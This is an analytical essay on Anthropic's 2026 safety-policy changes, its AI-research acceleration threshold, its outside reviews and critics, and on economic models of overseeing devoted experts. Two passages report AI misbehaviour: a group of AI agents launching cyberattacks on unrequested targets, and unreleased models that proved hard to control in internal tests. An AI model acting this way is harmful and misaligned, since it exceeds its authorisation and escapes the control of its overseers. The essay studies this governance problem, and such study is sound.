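In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It removed this unilateral commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

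Anthropic argued in the new policy that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. It separated the steps it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

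A reasonable defence of this change is that a promise is bad if keeping it would do harm, and that withdrawing such a promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and finding excuses to break it later. In the hypothetical race above, a pause by a careful company with a narrow lead could easily raise the overall risk.

Anthropic already had less careful competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause constrains a company only when its rivals carry on. The company removed the promise just as its models were becoming powerful enough that it might have had to pause. The new version in effect promises restraint only as long as competitors show it too.

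The change also counts against the idea that a careful company can lead its rivals to behave better. Anthropic had hoped that others would adopt commitments like its own, and to some extent they did. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The companies seem either to have copied one another in weakening their pledges or to have responded separately to the same pressure.

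### Meeting the threshold

The rewritten policy soon faced a test. One danger Anthropic monitors is that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to keep up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for this in the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

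Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It gave a less reassuring account in a private version shared with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

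METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied progress at 1.97 times the old rate, just below the threshold of twice that rate. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best guess, but did not tell readers how close the company was to the threshold or how unsure it was which side it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the February risk report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

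Anthropic deserves some credit too. Outsiders know about the private version only because Anthropic gave it to a critic. From August to October, it also let METR interview about 15 employees and study benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff surveys. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

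The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The explanation is plausible, since a company worried about a reckless race should want to keep such details from its rivals. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the secrecy protects its commercial lead and makes its critics' conclusions harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished for fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all.

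In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and on November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a report saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

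The order of events suggests that METR's report may have hurried the announcement, though Anthropic was already warning that it was close. Either way, the company applied the stricter part of its definition, which counts expected progress as well as observed progress. The announcement was also less of a sacrifice because Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on November 19, and some investors would have been pleased to learn that its AI was making research so much faster.

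### The November critics

The day before the listing, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They called on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

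The main accusation has some support in Anthropic's filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the prospectus to mean that using AI to improve AI was central to the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei answers that such work ranges from using AI to write routine code, as developers have done for years, to letting models build their own successors without human involvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to do.

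Other parts of the statement are less fair. The signatories said Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its safety pledges, but the company published the February policy with its reasons, and co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed the change with Time magazine. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Strict rules may well be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one. But Amodei has proposed audits and speed limits that would bind Anthropic too, and he wants states to remain free to pass tougher laws in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

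The signatories disagree about a great deal. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Some may dislike Anthropic because they think it is reckless, and others because it favours regulation or competes with them. The number of signatories is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of what they think it should do.

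Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic were the most careful developer, because the company with the most advanced models would be the first to face any danger they pose.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had reportedly used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release such models.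 Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the risks, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

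These sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the report is hard to dismiss as an attack by outsiders, and it makes the argument that it's better for careful companies to win than for others to win harder to apply. If the careful companies can't reliably control their own best models, their winning may not be much less risky than somebody else winning.

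### Amodei's promise to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
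- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what others did, and had begun working with evaluators by November. The other steps depended on its rivals and governments. OpenAI's leaders have expressed similar views. Mills reported that Altman publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

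News organisations soon contrasted the essay with Anthropic's behaviour. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) highlighted METR's finding that the company was progressing about twice as fast. METR was mostly measuring work from before the September essay, and models take months to develop, so the finding doesn't show that Amodei broke his word, but it does show how much Anthropic would have to change.

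At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz, and that he would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it moved more than 100 staff to safety work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

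Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed about how much the delay would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants governments to require would postpone it by about two months.

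These estimates come from the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. But Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because if Anthropic has a three-month lead, it could lose almost half of it in a six-week delay that hardly slows the industry. A company acting alone bears most of the burden of caution, and the public gets only a small benefit. This is the best reason for Anthropic to want binding rules for everyone. It also gives the company a reason to put off larger sacrifices until such rules exist, which may never happen.

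*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign of reliability, or they may have reacted to something else. Either way, the company has not yet shown whether it would accept a delay that its shareholders opposed.

### Comparing other developers

If devotion to safety made companies behave better, Anthropic and OpenAI should do better than developers such as Meta, which is not known for hiring people who fear AI. The summer 2026 edition of the safety index allows a rough comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies.

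| Company | Place | What reviewers praised | What they told it to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | Transparency and a detailed safety framework | Restore its promise to pause, and control military use better |
| OpenAI | 2nd | Broad testing, including by outsiders | Stop leaders from overriding its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | A fuller safety framework | Make clear who can halt a release |
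| Meta | 4th | A more detailed safety framework | Protect whistleblowers and stop suppressing dissent |
| xAI | 7th | No recent progress | Build a substantial safety team |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI got an F with 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company scored above a C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The two judgments are compatible, since the best of nine companies can still be dangerous. But the reviewers stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't cover that autumn's events.

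The ranking fits the idea that devotion helps, but several other explanations fit just as well. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have commercial reasons to want a cautious supplier, while Meta earns its money mainly from advertising. Large, rich companies can afford more safety staff than smaller ones such as Mistral, the French developer that came last. The law matters too. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and the reviewers thought the ratings of two Chinese developers largely reflected their country's regulations.

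A company trying to catch up with competitors may feel it has no time for tests, while a leader has more to lose from a scandal. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Pillay that AI teams had several times needed to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor. The index covers only nine companies, too few to separate the effects of money, size, law, competition and devotion, and it doesn't measure devotion.

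Changes in the ranking are another reason to doubt that devotion explains it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between two editions about seven months apart, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's staff probably didn't become much more devoted to safety in that time. The index gives a lot of weight to what companies publish, which they can improve quickly.

xAI is also an awkward example of a company without a mission. Musk has warned about extinction for longer than most of his rivals, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. Fear of AI evidently isn't enough to make a founder careful. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has a different theory of safety. He told an interviewer in 2025 that the best way to keep AI under control was to make sure it was "pretty equally distributed". But Meta was already preparing to move away from releasing its models openly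 that year, so its theory proved as flexible as OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises.

The Pentagon's demand in early 2026 offers a closer comparison, because several companies faced much the same request at about the same time. xAI agreed to all lawful uses. Only Anthropic refused, and it accepted the punishment that followed. Within hours of that punishment, OpenAI signed a deal and said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic. Anthropic's customers and recruits were also the most likely to expect a refusal, so even here it is hard to tell whether the company acted on principle or to protect its reputation.

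## When can decisions safely be left to devoted experts?

Most people cannot tell whether a new AI model is safe to release, so they depend on experts. The people who know most often care most about the outcome, and their aims may differ from everyone else's. Legislatures face the same problem with government officials, and political scientists and economists have modeled when to let those officials decide. In these models, the answer depends mainly on how far the expert's aims are from the public's and how much the expert's knowledge improves the decision.

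### Zealots in government offices

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) sorted officials by what they want. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want security and convenience. Others mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Statesmen are loyal to society as a whole, advocates to an organisation or a broad set of policies, and zealots to one narrow policy. Downs's example of a zealot's cause was Billy Mitchell's campaign for military aircraft. Mitchell attacked his superiors so fiercely that the US Army court-martialled him in 1925, but the Second World War showed that he had been largely right about air power.

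The leaders of AI companies tend to present themselves as statesmen. Downs thought that even real statesmen seek power partly because they enjoy having influence. Wanting power therefore does not show that a leader is insincere, but it does make statesmen hard to tell from zealots.

Downs left profit-making companies out of his theory because customers judge what they produce, but he included departments whose work no market can value. An AI company's safety team is such a department, because nobody buys its reports and sales figures won't show if they are bad.

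Downs expected officials to distort what they tell their superiors, so the people at the top get too optimistic a picture. If four layers of managers each leave out a fifth of the bad news they receive, the chief executive hears only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of it. Zealots also distort the orders they receive to suit what Downs called their "sacred policies". He noted that organisations recruit for shared goals, as Anthropic does, because they are cheaper to run when members have the same goals. But colleagues who share a goal may also leave out the same bad news.

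*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a model of a legislature and an official to explain why a legislature would put up with zealots. The official is either a zealot, who cares about policy, or a slacker, who cares only about pay and effort.

1. The legislature sets the range of policies the official may choose from, which is the official's discretion.
2. The official decides whether to put effort into becoming an expert in the job.
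3. The official chooses a policy within the range.
4. The official either leaves for a better-paid job or tries to stay on, in which case the legislature may grant more discretion.

Slackers never become experts, because they gain nothing from expertise, and they leave for better-paid jobs. Zealots become experts and stay, but only if they expect enough freedom to use what they have learned. Discretion is therefore a reward that only zealots value. Since it cannot have neutral experts, the legislature must choose between experts who bend policy towards their own aims and clerks who know little. It does better with clerks when the zealots' aims are very different from its own, or when the problem is so predictable that expertise adds little.

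Having more zealots can even reduce expertise. If nearly every candidate is a zealot, each can take the better-paid job and trust a successor to learn what is needed. Job security increases expertise, because zealots are more willing to learn when they expect to stay long enough to use the knowledge.

Gailmard and Patty's argument for discretion is weaker for AI companies than for government. They limit it to knowledge that is worth most in one job, since the labour market already rewards portable skills. Researchers would learn to train powerful models however much freedom the public gave their employer, because several companies would pay them well for it. The argument fits government inspectors better, because few talented people will spend years learning to examine AI models if ministers ignore what they find.

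### A worked example

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a number represents how quickly a company releases a new model, with higher numbers meaning faster. The best choice is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the public's loss is the square of the error. If the public cannot tell where the best choice lies, it picks 0 and loses 1/3 on average.

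An expert knows the best choice but adds *b* to it, because she wants faster releases than are good for the public. The public then loses *b*² every time, so letting her decide pays only if

*b*² < 1/3, which means *b* < 0.58 approximately

The public loses 0.09 with an expert whose *b* is 0.3, much less than it would lose from guessing. With an expert whose *b* is 0.8, it loses 0.64, almost twice as much as from guessing.

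The public could also let the expert decide but forbid anything above a ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − *b*. For the expert with a *b* of 0.8, a ceiling of 0.2 reduces the public's loss from 0.64 to 0.30, slightly less than the loss from guessing. But she would choose the ceiling whenever the best choice was above −0.6, which is four times in five, so she has little reason to find out the facts. If her own loss is the squared distance between the choice and what she wants, knowing the facts reduces it by 0.33 when she has full freedom but by only 0.01 under the ceiling. If she stops learning and always picks 0.2, the public loses 0.37, which is more than it would lose by guessing.

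By contrast, when *b* is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.7, knowing the facts is still worth 0.30 to the expert. Limits therefore discourage learning least among experts whose aims are close to the public's.

An expert may also break the limit. Gailmard, in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, modelled officials who can exceed their limits at some loss to themselves, overseen by a legislature that can spend resources investigating before it delegates. For an AI company, that loss might come from a fine or a scandal, and a limit does little to restrain the company if neither is likely.

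### Hidden aims and permanent mistakes

So far the public has known *b*. Suppose instead that half of all experts have a *b* of 0.1 and half have a *b* of 0.9, and nobody can tell them apart. The public's average loss is then (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, which is worse than guessing, even though the experts' average *b* of 0.5 looks safe. This is because the bad experts do far more harm than the good ones prevent.

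Total devotion can make it harder to judge how far a developer's preferences differ from the public's, because a founder who has pledged to give away most of a fortune might still want to move much faster than the public would.

Measuring loss by squared error also assumes that people can recover from every mistake. Suppose that releasing a model too fast by more than 0.5 causes permanent damage, which adds 10 to the loss. A public that has to guess will then be cautious and choose −0.5.

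| Who decides | Loss if mistakes are recoverable | Loss if large overshoots are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The public, guessing | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| An expert with *b* = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| An expert with *b* = 0.8 | 0.64 | 10.64 |
| An unknown expert (19 in 20 have *b* = 0.3, the rest 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.62 |

A good expert is more valuable when mistakes can do permanent damage, because without one the public has to be very cautious about everything. But trusting an expert who might be bad is also much riskier. The public can easily tolerate one bad expert in twenty when mistakes are recoverable, but that same rate is enough to make delegating a mistake when the damage is permanent.

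In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why keeping the decision and asking the expert only for advice works badly when her aims differ from the public's. If everyone knows that the expert wants faster releases, nobody can trust the exact number she gives. In the original example with recoverable mistakes, an expert with a *b* of 0.3 can credibly tell the public only whether the best choice is above or below −0.6. The public then loses 0.17, almost twice what it would lose by letting her decide. An expert with a *b* of 0.8 cannot credibly tell the public anything.

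That assumes the public knows the expert's bias. If the public has to infer it from her reports, an expert whose bias *b* is 0.8 can pass for one whose bias is 0.3. AI companies make the decisions and also run most of the tests outsiders use to judge them, so giving outsiders their own information may be more useful than adding another rule.

### When a biased official is useful

Sometimes an employer should want an official whose aims differ from its own. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that in a range of public agencies, officials biased against the people they deal with produce better results.

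A 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives the example of a shop assistant who makes random errors in giving change. Customers complain when they get too little but not when they get too much, so the manager hears about only one kind of error. Similarly, taxpayers protest when inspectors wrongly pursue them but not when they get away with cheating, so the tax office gains from inspectors who are a little hostile to taxpayers. Patients, however, want heart surgery only if they really need it, so a doctor who cares more about patients will try harder to get the diagnosis right.

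An AI company's customers resemble the taxpayers. They will complain loudly if they can't get access to a powerful model, but they have no reason to object if the model they get has a hidden danger to other people. This suggests staffing safety teams with people more cautious than the public would be, to offset this mostly one-sided pressure. Carla, who is devoted to making sure AI harms nobody, might be a good choice even if she would be too cautious to run the whole company.

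However, in the model, when potential applicants disagree enough about what the agency should do, it attracts both the people the employer wants most and those it wants least, while people with moderate views stay away. A police force might attract both people who want to protect the public and people who want to bully it. A safety team could likewise attract people who want to stop dangerous launches and people who want to let them go ahead, and both groups might seem passionate in interviews.

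### Checks on AI companies

A check can reduce an expert's bias, reveal it, or limit the damage it does. The main checks on frontier AI developers do these things to different degrees, and devoted insiders could weaken all of them.

| Check | What it mainly does | How devoted insiders could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reduces bias from money and can limit damage by replacing directors | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it together |
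| OpenAI's foundation | Can limit damage by replacing directors or halting a release | Staff can threaten to leave, as they did in 2023 |
| Internal safety teams | Reveal problems to managers | Leaders can overrule them or hire people who agree with them |
| Auditors promised to the White House | Reveal problems to outsiders | The company chooses them and can withhold evidence |
| Illinois's audits from 2028 | Reveal problems every year, by law | The company still knows far more than the auditor |
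| California's whistleblower law | Reveals what insiders know | True believers may see nothing to report |

### Anthropic's trust

According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company. They can therefore judge a costly delay without considering their own finances.

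Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in late October. All four had careers and reputations before Anthropic existed, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the company. But they probably depend on its experts to explain what its models can do.

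*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board in early October, before the stock market listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, and the chief executive broke ties. With one seat empty, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to appoint.

The trust's original design also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this override as a failsafe to protect shareholders. Critics worried, for example in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that investors could use it to overrule the trustees.

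Since then, power has moved from investors to founders. When Anthropic listed, it created a single share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. It lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

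This protects a founder who wants to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but equally one who is badly wrong about safety. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that employees also got special shares, which would carry tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a good check on greedy investors but a weaker one on insiders who all believe in the same plan. Overruling it would still take broad agreement, so it could be quite effective when insiders are divided.

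### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has stronger formal powers. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The company also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

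At the time of the restructuring, though, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. They were unlikely to reject as foundation directors a plan they had already approved as company directors. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, was an exception because he joined the company's board only as an observer.

Because the foundation owns a large stake in the company, a delay that hurt the share price would also reduce the money the foundation could give to charity. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict. A foundation director could sincerely believe that releasing a model would pay for medical research that saves thousands of lives. That motive is less selfish than wanting a bonus, but it would also bias the director towards release.

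Formal powers may also be hard to use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman in 2023. The new arrangement does nothing to prevent another staff revolt. A board would probably be more likely to survive one if it had evidence to show the staff, which is another reason for independent audits.

### Safety teams and auditors

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no deadlines at first, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and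 announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Most of the large developers already had safety staff, so a new team may change little unless it can report directly to the board. Downs thought leaders need extra channels that bypass middle managers, even though these look inefficient, because leaders cannot otherwise tell how distorted the official reports are. The board committee could be such a channel if safety staff can speak to it without their managers present.

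The promise about auditors is easy to keep, because a company only has to hire one. Stan reports that the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. Each company also seems free to choose its own auditor and write the standards the auditor will use, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make a large difference to how honestly they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different system. The researchers allocated auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, so the auditors did not depend on the factories for work. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and the researchers later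 paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The factories were ordinary businesses, and smoke is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. But the changes would be easy to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors. This matters more when a company is devoted to its mission, because if it is sure of its own goodness, it may think an auditor who is friendly to it is just being sensible.

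Illinois has gone further than the accord. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a state law signed in July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Companies cannot drop a legal duty when competition intensifies, as several did with their pledges to pause. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making its own accord binding too. But 2028 is a long way off at the current pace of AI, and the value of a legal right to audit depends on what evidence auditors are allowed to see and publish, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed.

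Auditors could also develop biases of their own. Downs proposed as a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another. If auditing firms recruit mainly from AI companies, they may share many of those companies' assumptions.

### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives whistleblower protection to AI company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously and keep their directors informed about the reports.

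The law would protect Ana if she reported that Ben had lied about the outside testing, provided she reasonably believed the lie concealed a catastrophic danger. It would protect her less if the danger were uncertain or merely serious, and not at all if she went straight to a newspaper. A colleague in sales who overheard the lie would have to rely on other laws.

Protection also helps only people who keep quiet out of fear, but Ben keeps quiet because he thinks the lie was right. In a company full of people like him, an anonymous hotline might receive no calls, and the directors could take the silence as good news.

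Rewards may encourage more employees to report wrongdoing than protection alone. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A reward would also have to be very large to tempt an AI researcher who already has shares worth $40 million.

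### A check from medicine

Medicine is the closest example of a mission-driven field that has learned not to rely on its experts' devotion. In many large trials of new treatments, the doctors running the trial cannot see the results as they come in. A separate board of experts sees them and can recommend stopping the trial early.

In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The theory was so convincing that some doctors thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs anyway, and its board recommended stopping two of them in 1989. Of the 730 patients who had taken either drug, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 who had taken a placebo.

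The doctors had every reason to want their patients to live, and more devotion would not have shown them that they were wrong. The board had the figures, so it did not need to doubt anyone's motives. One famous success does not show how often such boards work, and deaths are much easier to count than the risks of an unreleased model. But the board had both direct access to the evidence and enough authority to stop the work, a combination that AI companies' overseers seldom have.
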